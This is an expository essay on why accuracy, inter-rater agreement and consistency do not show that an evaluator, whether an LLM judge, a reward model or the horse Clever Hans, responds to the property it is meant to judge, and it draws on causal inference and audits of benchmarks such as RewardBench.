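# Why consistency and agreement with ground truth do not show that an evaluation responds to its object

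## What would it mean for an evaluation to respond to its object?

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, and the horse tapped out the answer. Psychologists have used the case ever since to illustrate a general problem with evaluation. An evaluator, such as an examiner, a panel of raters, or a language model that grades other models' output, can pass the usual checks even when its verdicts depend on something other than what it should judge. Those checks are whether its verdicts match known answers, agree with other raters' verdicts, and stay the same when a question is repeated.

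### A horse that gave the right answers

Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the inquiry, described in his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) how hard the evidence was to dismiss. Thousands of people, including first-rate trick trainers, had watched the horse over a period of months without finding a regular signal. Then a zoologist named Schillings arrived as a sceptic, put questions himself while the owner, von Osten, was away, and got correct answers. Observers reasonably gave this great weight, because if von Osten had been signalling to the horse, it should have failed with a stranger. Each new questioner who succeeded ruled out another possible source of signals, until real calculation looked like the only explanation left. But the successful questioners all knew the answer and were waiting for it, and nobody had removed that condition.

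A commission of thirteen men examined Hans in September 1904. It asked only whether anyone was deliberately signaling to the horse, and found that nobody was. It also thought that involuntary signs of the familiar kinds could be ruled out. The commission recommended further study and did not declare that Hans could think, though many readers believed it had.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, carried out that study. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so that fatigue or a bad mood in the horse could not explain the failures. In one series, Hans had to tap the number shown on a card. He was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of the 49 trials in which only Hans could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered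 another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the problems knowing the totals, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

Pfungst next looked for the sense Hans was using to get the answers. He fitted Hans with large blinders and stood beside him to ask for numbers, sometimes in his view and sometimes out of it. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see Pfungst and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner bent slightly forward at the head and trunk, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Questioners did this without knowing it. Once Pfungst knew about the jerk, he could get a wrong answer by suppressing it, or any answer he liked by making it on purpose. As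 far as he could tell, Hans never looked at the cards or the objects.

It was hard to keep Hans from seeing the cue. The blinders von Osten first supplied were so small that the horse could perhaps see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether it had. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner. Counted that way, Hans was right a little over half the time with its view supposedly blocked, so the visual cue seemed unnecessary to explain its answers. In a test of the calendar, Hans gave 4 correct answers out of 14 although the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper, who did know them, was standing nearby.

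In the ordinary exhibitions, the horse tapped four times when shown a 4 and seven times when shown a 7. The card did affect the tapping, but only through the questioner, who knew the answer. Because the number on the card and the questioner's expectation always changed together, more exhibitions could not have shown which of the two the horse was following, even with new questioners, as long as they also knew the answers. Pfungst changed the card without letting the questioner see it, so the questioner had no particular answer to expect.

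### The item and the object

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an evaluator as a function *J*(*x*, *c*) = *y*, which takes an item *x* and a criterion *c* and returns a verdict *y*. With Hans, the item was a card, the criterion was "what number does it show?", and the verdict was a count of taps. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. Its item may be an essay, its criterion "is the argument sound?", and its verdict a mark out of ten. A reward model is also an evaluator. It is trained to score outputs, and developers use the scores to select among outputs or to train another model.

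The object of an evaluation is the property of the item that the criterion specifies, such as the number on a card or the soundness of an argument. Ground truth is the set of reference labels people use to score the evaluator, usually human judgements or known answers. A stable correlate is a property that usually accompanies the object in the available data and that an evaluator can detect without detecting the object itself.

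What counts as the object depends on the criterion as well as the item. Chen and colleagues give the case of an edit that changes only the register of a passage. This edit changes the correct verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if the criterion is whether the claims go beyond their evidence. The size of an edit does not determine whether the correct verdict changes either. Changing two words can turn a modest claim into an overreaching one, while a completely rewritten paragraph may claim exactly what it did before.

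Hans is a misleading guide to language-model judges in one respect. The horse's cue was a bystander's posture, which lay outside the item, so hiding the bystander exposed the horse's reliance on it. The cues available to a judge of essays are mostly in the essay itself, such as length, polish, confident phrasing and tidy formatting. A judge that goes by length therefore does respond to the item. Its accuracy collapses when the essay is removed, and its verdict may well change when a different essay is substituted. Neither result is evidence that the judge responds to the object, because a different essay will usually differ in length as well as in soundness.

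### An ordinary validation report

Researchers who use a language model as a judge now commonly publish some evidence that it is reliable enough for their purpose. For example, *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 653 questions with images from Korean online communities to test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each question has a checklist of one to five requirements. The main judge, GPT-5-Mini, marks each requirement as met, partly met or not met, and must quote a line of the response as evidence and give a short reason.

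To test the judge, Choi and colleagues drew 250 responses, fifty from each fifth of the score range, so that the sample included bad and middling answers as well as good ones. GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all of them under the same protocol. Pearson correlations between pairs of judges, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship, ranged from 0.863 to 0.903. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.867, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. Four people then rated the appropriateness of GPT-5-Mini's judgements on a five-point scale, and Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 for this test.

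This is ordinary good practice, and better than many evaluations get. The conclusion is also measured. Choi and colleagues say that the judge provides "a stable and human-aligned evaluation signal", which the figures support. They do not say that the verdicts depend on whether a response meets the requirements. A reader who draws that conclusion goes beyond the report, much as readers in 1904 went beyond what the commission said.

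They also examined the cases of low agreement and traced most of them to excessive leniency or superficial keyword matching. Whether keyword matching is an error depends on the requirement. One question in the set shows a worm-like creature from the sea off Jeju Island, and the checklist item is whether the answer includes the creature's correct name. The presence of the name is very nearly the object of that evaluation, so it is appropriate for a judge to look for the word. Another question shows a spoiled bacterial culture, and the checklist item is whether the answer explains that the surface of the medium had not fully dried. An answer could mention drying only to rule it out, and a judge that looked for the word would still give credit. In most answers, the word and the explanation may occur together often enough that high agreement cannot show which one the judge is responding to.

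### Reliability, validity and cause

Psychologists face a version of this problem with their tests, and they distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, such as on a second occasion, with a second rater, or with a reworded item. Validity, as most practitioners understand it, is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. Larroulet Philippi (2020) traces this intuitive idea to the psychologist Truman Kelley in 1927 and notes that the experts who have tried to make it precise have not agreed on one account.

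An instrument can be reliable without being valid. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer fixed at one reading, which no disturbance can change. Anyone could easily detect that fault by checking it against a second thermometer on a cold morning. Clever Hans is a harder case, because the horse's answers were both consistent and correct when the questioner knew the answer.

An evaluation can agree with ground truth without responding to what it is supposed to measure. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but teaching a child to read does not change the child's shoe size. However strong the correlation, shoe size is not a valid measure of reading. It would count as one, to some degree, on a view that was once standard in psychology, which held that a test is valid to the degree that its scores correlate with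 an accepted criterion. J. P. Guilford concluded from this view in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Scoring a language-model judge against human labels is much the same procedure as validating a test in this way.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, include that reason in their definition of validity. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. The foot gauge fails because reading ability has no effect on its measurements. They conclude that someone who wants to validate a test should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

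The definition requires that the attribute exist, and a criterion like "overall quality" may not meet that requirement. Each rater may combine accuracy, clarity and brevity in different proportions, in which case there is no single property for the verdict to depend on. Length might even be a legitimate part of the mixture. The soundness of an argument or the truth of a factual claim is a better candidate for such a property.

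The causal half of the definition is too weak to rule out the case of Hans. Von Osten and his horse, taken together as one instrument, satisfied it, because the number on the card did cause the taps. A judge that reads length can satisfy it too, if sound arguments tend to be longer because they have more steps to set out. Soundness then affects the verdict through length, so the judge is valid under the definition. The definition therefore needs a condition on how the object affects the verdict. Every instrument relies on some intermediate process, as a thermometer relies on the expansion of mercury, and this is fine when the process is part of the instrument. It is a problem when the object affects the verdict only through another property of the item, or through something in its surroundings, that could have been different while the object stayed the same.

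An evaluation responds to its object when its verdict causally depends on that object, so that changing the object alone changes the verdict in the right direction. "Alone" means that the item's other properties and its surroundings stay the same. Pfungst did this in his trials by changing the card without changing anyone's expectation. This is related to the view of some philosophers that a belief must track the fact it is about.

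This causal account is narrower than much of what people now mean by validity, and it has always had rivals. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, but contrast it with current guidelines, which tie validity to whether an interpretation of the scores is acceptable, even when that interpretation has nothing to do with measurement. Larroulet Philippi objects that one sometimes cannot say how valid an instrument is without saying what research it is for. The objection has a point, since foot length might be a good enough measure for a school that only needed to sort children roughly by age. But it concerns how much responsiveness a use requires. Whether an evaluator's verdicts depend on the object is a question of fact, and the answer is the same however the scores will be used.

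An evaluation can also respond to its object without being accurate, or be accurate without responding to it. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is always wrong, but its reading still rises and falls with the temperature. Similarly, a harsh examiner may mark every essay two grades too low but never miss a flaw. Both need only a correction. A judge that considers only length may be right far more often than the harsh examiner, agree with other judges that do the same, and return the same verdict every time, as a short calculation can show.

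## How can one correlate produce accuracy, agreement and stability together?

Suppose two judges read short arguments and mark each one sound or unsound. The content judge follows the reasoning, though it sometimes makes mistakes. The surface judge considers only polish (fluent sentences, tidy structure and a confident tone), marking polished arguments sound and rough ones unsound. Real judges probably mix the two, but these extreme cases let us calculate what each of the usual checks would show.

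### Two causal graphs

A causal graph uses dots for variables and arrows from causes to their effects. Careful writers tend to reason well and write well, so in both judges' graphs, one arrow runs from the writer's care to the soundness of the argument and another runs from care to polish. The graphs differ only in the arrow to the verdict, which starts at soundness for the content judge and at polish for the surface judge.

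The surface judge's verdict still predicts soundness through the writer's care, just as shoe size predicts reading ability through age.

If soundness and polish always coincide, every argument in a collection is either sound and polished or unsound and rough. The surface judge gets every argument right, and so would a content judge that made no errors. Their verdicts would be identical, as would any statistics calculated from them. Letting the content judge err on one item in ten would not distinguish the two, because a surface judge that erred equally often would produce the same frequencies. A larger collection would not distinguish them either, because it would only contain more arguments of the same two types.

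A shared cause is only one reason two properties of a text may be correlated. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes others, using programs that predict a label from text. One property may lead to another, as when an enthusiastic shopper writes a longer, more detailed review, which other shoppers then find more helpful. The way people collect the data can also create a correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least a hundred reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, genre will predict rating in the dataset. Likewise, a researcher who takes good arguments from an edited magazine and bad ones from an internet forum will find few that are sound but rough, because the magazine's editors rejected them or cleaned them up.

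### Observing a property and setting it

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference between observation and intervention with two dice. An observer sees only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if somebody misreports the sum as 2, the dice don't change, and the difference is 0 with its usual probability of one in six.

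Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes the observational quantity *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that one has observed *x*, from the interventional quantity *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when somebody sets *x* from outside, regardless of its usual causes. To test a judge, the intervention must set one property while holding the other fixed. An editor might break the reasoning of a polished argument without changing its polish, or roughen the prose without changing the reasoning.

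Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation can by itself show what an intervention would do. For example, a shop cannot tell from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its price, because customers may have responded to earlier price rises under different conditions.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this claim, the causal hierarchy theorem. They represent a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from other variables and chance. Together, the mechanisms fix the answers to three layers of questions: what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For almost all systems, the answers at one layer do not determine the answers at the layers above it. Observations never determine all the answers about interventions, because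 for any system there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

One of their examples shows how this is possible. Half of a group of patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the treatment. The treatment may do nothing. Or a quarter of the patients might recover only with the treatment, but never take it when left to themselves. The records would be the same either way. If doctors gave everyone the treatment, half would recover in the first case and three quarters in the second. Similarly, if polish always accompanies soundness in a collection, the records don't show how the judge would treat a sound but rough argument.

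The theorem still allows causes to be learned from observations with the help of assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that much of their field does this, for instance by assuming which variables can affect which. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also say that the subject requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. With a judge, however, the most useful assumption would be that polish does not affect the verdict, which is one of the things a validation is meant to find out.

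A language-model judge is a program, so anyone can find out what it does with a whole text by running it. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that for language models the distinction between the three layers disappears, at least when one conditions only on the root variable, which for a judge is the text it receives. Nothing inside the judge causes that text, so it makes no difference whether the text arrived in the ordinary way or an experimenter supplied it. But soundness and polish are properties within the text. If they always occur together in ordinary essays, running the judge on more of those essays cannot show which one it responds to. Experiments on judges are easy to run, though, because a judge can mark an essay before and after an edit, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it.

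### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose that half of all arguments are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones are polished, compared with 10% of the unsound ones. The surface judge reports polish without error. The content judge assesses soundness, with an independent 10% chance of error at each reading, so if it misjudges an argument once, it will probably get it right the next time.

Each judge is right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two sets of verdicts, corrected for chance, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Here chance would produce 50% agreement, so each judge's kappa against the truth is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

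They differ in consistency. The surface judge always gives a text the same verdict. The content judge gives the same verdict twice with probability 0.82, because it is right both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and wrong both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The same calculation applies to agreement with a second content judge and to paraphrases, since each involves a new reading with a new chance of error.

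| Check | Surface judge | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa against the truth | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same verdict on a repeat reading | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Agreement with a second judge of the same kind | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Same verdict after a paraphrase that keeps polish | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Verdict changes when only soundness flips | 0% | 82% |
| Verdict changes when only polish flips | 100% | 18% |

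A team that ran only the first five checks would find the judges equally accurate and the surface judge much more consistent. It would reasonably choose the surface judge, which is the wrong one if the aim is to judge soundness. Comparing the surface judge's verdicts with those of content judges would not help much either, because a surface judge and a content judge agree on 82% of arguments, the same rate as two content judges.

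The inconsistency that counts against the content judge is also easy to reduce. If it reads each argument three times and takes the majority verdict, its accuracy rises from 90% to about 97%, because it rarely makes the same mistake twice. Repeated readings don't improve the surface judge's accuracy, because it makes the same mistakes every time.

The last two rows of the table show what happens under intervention. If an editor makes sound arguments unsound and unsound ones sound but leaves the polish unchanged, the surface judge never changes its verdict. The content judge changes its verdict in 82% of cases. In 81% of cases it is right both before and after the edit, and in 1% it is wrong both times, so its verdict moves in the wrong direction. If the editor changes only the polish, the surface judge reverses every verdict, while the content judge reverses 18%.

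The content judge would also change 18% of its verdicts if it reread the same arguments unedited, so that figure does not mean that polish has a small effect on it. An experimenter therefore needs to know how often a judge changes its verdict on unedited texts before attributing a change to an edit.

Chen and colleagues define two rates for such tests. Irrelevant edits leave the correct verdict unchanged, and the invariance rate, *S*, is the share of these edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same. Relevant edits change the correct verdict, and the sensitivity rate, *R*, is the share of these edits after which the judge's verdict changes. When the irrelevant edits are paraphrases that keep the polish, the surface judge has an *S* of 1.00 and an *R* of 0. When the irrelevant edits change the polish, its *S* is also 0. Chen and colleagues therefore hold that interpreting the two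 rates requires knowing which edits the experimenters used.

Chen and colleagues also prove that for any pair of invariance and sensitivity rates between 0 and 1, some possible judge has exactly those rates. Their thermometer fixed at one reading is an extreme case, with perfect invariance and no sensitivity. The proof uses an artificial judge that changes its verdict at random, at a chosen rate for each class of edit. It therefore shows that high invariance does not guarantee sensitivity, but not how often the two differ in practice. However, the real judges that Chen and colleagues tested were much less sensitive than invariant.

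### The few items that tell the judges apart

A test set of 200 arguments with these proportions has 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones. Polish matches soundness in 180 of them. The other 20 are 10 sound arguments in rough prose and 10 unsound ones in polished prose. The surface judge gets all of the 180 right and all of the 20 wrong. The content judge gets about 162 of the 180 right and about 18 of the 20. Both judges therefore get about 180 right in total, and they differ only when the two groups are scored separately.

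The 20 arguments are also the ones a careful researcher might be tempted to leave out. If polish somewhat sways human raters too, they will disagree most about arguments that are well written but poorly reasoned, or the reverse. Researchers often clean a dataset by dropping disputed items. If that removed exactly these 20, the surface judge would score 100% on the rest and the content judge would still score about 90%.

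A closer match between polish and soundness has a similar effect. At 99%, only about 2 of the 200 arguments distinguish the judges, and the surface judge is now 99% accurate, compared with 90% for the other judge. A random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of containing no such argument, and collecting 20 of them would take about 2,000 arguments. Errors in the reference labels add to the problem. If annotators mislabel 2% of the arguments, about four more will seem to have mismatched polish and soundness, twice as many as really do. At 100%, the surface judge is perfectly accurate and no sample, however large, contains an argument that distinguishes the judges. Real test sets fall along this range, and Chen and colleagues find that surface form alone predicts the labels of several public test sets better than chance.

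While the match is imperfect, it is possible to estimate the effect of soundness without editing anything, provided that somebody has recorded polish. Pearl gives a formula for this kind of adjustment. Applied to the judges, it is:

*P*(verdict | do(soundness)) = Σ *P*(verdict | soundness, polish) × *P*(polish)

The sum is over the two values of polish. We find how often the judge marks sound arguments as sound, separately for polished and rough ones, and weight each rate by that level of polish's share of the whole collection. For the surface judge, the result is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same calculation for unsound arguments also gives 0.5, so soundness makes no difference to this judge's verdicts. Without the adjustment, the surface judge marks 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones as sound, which looks like a large effect. For the content judge, the figures are 90% and 10%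 both before and after the adjustment.

The calculation for sound arguments gives half its weight to the rough ones. The test set contains ten of these when the match is 90%, about one when it is 99%, and none when it is 100%. At 100% the formula is undefined, because nobody can calculate how often a judge does something in cases that never occur. Statisticians call the requirement that every relevant combination occurs "positivity".

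The adjustment also works only for correlates that someone has recorded. Suppose a judge scores arguments only by length, and sound arguments tend to be longer even among equally polished ones. After the adjustment for polish, soundness will still seem to affect the verdict, although the judge does not assess it.

Veitch and colleagues study this limit in general terms. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property would never change its output, and they work out what patterns such a predictor must produce in ordinary data, depending on how the data arose. In the present example, a judge that is invariant to polish should mark polished and rough arguments as sound equally often among the sound arguments, and equally often among the unsound ones. The content judge meets this condition. It still marks 82% of all polished arguments as sound and only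 18% of all rough ones, because most polished arguments are sound, so pooling sound and unsound arguments would wrongly suggest that it responds to polish. Producing the correct pattern is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, which Veitch and colleagues describe as a fundamental restriction of observational data.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Researchers in machine learning had described this problem under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, before Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought the cases together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In one demonstration, they trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the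 stars always at the top right or bottom left. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. A rule based on size would also have passed the original test, since the moons were smaller. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that chance events in training can affect which rule a model learns. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, and they trace underspecification to a lack of positivity. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate the similarity of sentences, varying only the random seeds. Every version's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But when they compared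 how strongly each version associated professions with men or women against actual employment, the correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where different rules are equally accurate, from cases where the shortcut is more accurate, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they already suspected. When polish matches soundness 90% of the time, the two judges are equally accurate, and someone choosing by accuracy alone might pick either. When it matches 99% of the time, the surface judge is more accurate, so they would pick that one.

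An early experiment came close to changing only the soundness of an argument. The task was to read a reason and a claim and choose which of two further statements, called warrants, made the reason support the claim. BERT had scored 77%, three points below people, according to *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (2022), but certain words in the warrants, such as "not", were clues to the right answer. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) added a second version of each item with the claim negated. This made the other warrant correct without changing the wording of either, so a clue that pointed to the right answer in one version pointed to the wrong answer in the other. After training on the original items, BERT scored at best 53% on the set containing both versions and 50% on average, the same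 as guessing. A score near human level was therefore compatible with relying almost entirely on a correlate. BERT is far weaker than current language models, so the result is little evidence of how well they follow arguments.

Reward models can be underspecified too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that high accuracy on familiar preference data does not necessarily make a reward model a good guide for training. To test what happens when the outputs change, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models using the same data. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries predicted 71.4% of held-out human preferences on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage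 points.

Each reward model then chose the best of 16 new outputs. On both the summary and the dialogue tasks, two reward models built on different language models chose different outputs more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may have been over outputs of nearly equal quality. But the outputs a reward model chose also systematically received higher scores from reward models built on the same language model than from those built on a different one. Reward models built on the same language model therefore agreed partly because they made the same mistakes.

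Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models gave better results than using one, especially when they came from different language models. Combining them did not help with errors that all of them shared. For instance, assistants trained to score well on helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats.

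## Does matching the ground truth show that the evaluator read the object?

Accuracy against reference labels is evidence that an evaluator responds to its object only to the extent that nobody could predict the labels without the object. The surface judge is right 90% of the time without assessing soundness, so another judge's score of 90% on the same arguments is no reason to think that it assesses soundness. A report of an evaluator's accuracy should therefore include the accuracy of a predictor that has no access to the object.

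### Answering from half the question

Researchers in language processing ran this check in 2018 on natural language inference. Each item in this task has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The object is a relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) proposes that any system for the task should depend on both sentences.

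*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that did well when it received only the hypotheses, split into words and word pairs. The way people had written the hypotheses gave clues to the correct labels. For example, one premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that follows from it says that at least three people are on the dock, which a writer can produce by leaving out details such as gender. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose by saying that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradictory one says that she is *not* taking money for them. A classifier can learn that vague sentences are usually implied, that sentences with an added purpose are usually neutral, and that "not" usually signals a contradiction, whatever the premise is.

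*Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that a small language model reached 88.3% accuracy on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a widely used dataset, when trained on both premises and hypotheses. The same model reached 69.4% when trained on hypotheses alone. Guessing among three equally common labels would give about 33%, so about 36 of the 55 points that the full model gained over guessing were available without the premise. The full model probably did use the premise, since it scored about 19 points higher than the hypothesis-only model. But a score of 70% on this dataset would be no evidence that a system had used the premise.

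Some success without the premise may be legitimate. A system might use world knowledge to reject a hypothesis that is hardly ever true, and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* accepts that this could count as part of understanding language, though it is not in the spirit of the task. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in datasets whose hypotheses were written by language models rather than people. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that different models leave similar clues.

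### Validation power

Chen and colleagues turn this check into a measure of a set of labels, which they call validation power:

*VP* = *a*(human) − *a*(impoverished)

The first term is the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with the labels. The second is the agreement that the best predictor in a fixed family reaches without access to the object. Both terms are corrected for chance, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. When the difference is near zero, even high agreement with the labels does not show whether the evaluator read the object, because a predictor can reach the human ceiling without it.

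In the example of sound and polished arguments, polish predicts soundness with a kappa of 0.80. If careful readers match the labels on 98% of arguments, a kappa of 0.96, validation power is 0.16, and only a score between 0.80 and 0.96 shows that a judge uses something besides polish. If the readers match only 90% of the labels, validation power is zero. If polish matches soundness 99% of the time, its kappa is 0.98, and validation power is slightly negative even when readers match 98% of the labels.

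The measure gives an upper limit on validation power, because the impoverished predictors are a fixed and fairly weak set. A better predictor might recover more of the labels without the object, which would lower validation power. For the same reason, a judge that beats all the impoverished predictors may still rely on a correlate that none of them can detect.

Validation power also depends on how the evaluator receives the items. In what Chen and colleagues call per-item mode, it labels one response at a time. In paired mode, it picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. If the better response in a benchmark is always ten words shorter than the worse one, but the prompts call for anything from one sentence to five pages, the length of a single response is almost useless for predicting its label, while comparing the two lengths gives the right answer every time. Conversely, if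 every response to easy prompts is good and every response to hard prompts is bad, a predictor can do well in per-item mode by recognising the type of prompt, but this doesn't help it choose between two responses to the same prompt.

### What predictors recover without the object

Chen and colleagues audited five public label sets that researchers use to validate judges and reward models. One of them, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), tests reward models on 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse response. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are later tests of the same kind. MT-Bench supplied people's votes between two chatbots' answers, and HelpSteer2 supplied human ratings of single responses.

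The audit used three predictors. The first used only the length of the response. The second used ten simple measures, such as the number of line breaks and the rates of digits, capital letters and hedging words. The third used strings of three to five characters. All three were logistic regressions, which Chen and colleagues deliberately left untuned so that the result would not depend on how much effort went into tuning. None had access to the prompt or any evidence, so none could determine whether a response answered the question.

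Chen and colleagues fitted each predictor on part of a label set and tested it on the rest. They kept related items in the same part so that a predictor could not rely on recognising a topic from its training data. They also refitted the predictors on shuffled labels, a check called a permutation null. If a predictor still did well, the test would be faulty. In paired mode, the shuffled labels gave a kappa of at most 0.026, and the real labels gave a higher kappa in every set.

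| Label set | Source of the labels | Per-item kappa | Paired kappa | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in a constructed pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role in a constructed pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in a constructed pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 0.068 | – | – |

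Guessing would give 50% in paired mode. RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of its responses, comes closest to 50%. HelpSteer2 has no paired figure because it contains ratings, not comparisons.

Chen and colleagues emphasize the difference between the two modes, contrasting MT-Bench's 0.30 per item with its 67.4% in pairs. But the first number is a kappa and the second is an accuracy. MT-Bench's kappa rises from 0.300 per item to 0.348 in pairs, while the kappa for RewardBench and RM-Bench is lower in pairs. The results support their advice to test a label set in the mode in which people will use it, but don't show that per-item testing generally hides the problem.

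A larger gap in the audit is that it has no human ceiling for the public sets, so it gives the second term of validation power but never the difference. Lambert and colleagues report that annotator disagreement limits accuracy to between 60% and 70% on some older preference datasets. If the ceiling for MT-Bench's votes were 70%, surface predictors would come within three points of it, and a judge's agreement with the votes would be very little evidence that it had read the object. If the ceiling were 90%, a judge could outperform the surface predictors by more than 22 points.

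The 67.4% also does not show that any judge uses the cue. The predictors learned their cues from the label set, whereas a language model prompted to act as a judge may never have had those labels. Chen and colleagues tested how well the cues carried over from one set to another. Only 2 of the 20 possible combinations had comparable labels, and in those the kappa fell to 0.157 and 0.109, so much of what the predictors learned was specific to one set. A reward model trained on similar data is more likely to use the cue, because it can learn it in the same way the predictors did.

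Some of the recovery may come from content rather than surface form. The predictor uses strings of three to five characters, which include short words such as "not" and parts of longer ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it picks up some content. Their paper is a partly unfinished preprint from August 2026. The abstract reports a result about prompting models to be accurate, but the body lists that result as not yet measured.

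### Correct labels that prove little

For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same predictors on an example of their problem case, a dataset whose labels depend only on how each response was produced. The predictors picked the right response in 99.6% of pairs. Such labels can all be correct. If a researcher asks a model for one careful and one exaggerated summary of each article, the second probably does exaggerate. But the two instructions may also produce different lengths or habits of phrasing, and a judge can then match the labels without comparing either summary with the article.

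RewardBench has a milder version of this problem. In 100 of its pairs, the better response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, so anything that distinguishes the two models' writing also predicts the label. Lambert and colleagues had people check the pairs and discard bad ones, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves the difference in style. Another 105 pairs come from responses that GPT-4 had scored, so their original labels came from a language-model judge. The hardest of these pairs differed mostly in style, such as length, and the checkers accepted the given order as long as there was some reason for it.

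Lambert and colleagues knew that reward models tend to favour long responses, so they compared the average lengths of the better and worse responses in each part of the benchmark. For one part, they chose two models whose responses averaged almost the same length, 1,790 characters for the better model and 1,774 for the weaker one. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark generally keeps the better response no longer than the worse one. In the released data, however, the better response is longer in 40.3% of pairs. Choosing the shorter response is therefore right in 59.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 62.4% for the fitted predictors.

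The control had reversed the length cue, so the better response was now usually the shorter one. A reward model that favoured long responses would do badly, as intended, but one that favoured short responses would score above chance without assessing quality. Equal average lengths would not have prevented this. If the better response is 50 words shorter in four pairs and 200 words longer in a fifth, the average lengths are equal, but choosing the shorter response is right 80% of the time.

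The association between brevity and quality in RewardBench may be partly legitimate. In 354 of the pairs, the right response is a refusal, which is often shorter than the dangerous or offensive text it replaces. The refusals would still be correct if both responses were edited to the same length. But a reward model could get credit on those pairs by preferring short text, so its accuracy would not show whether it had recognised the danger.

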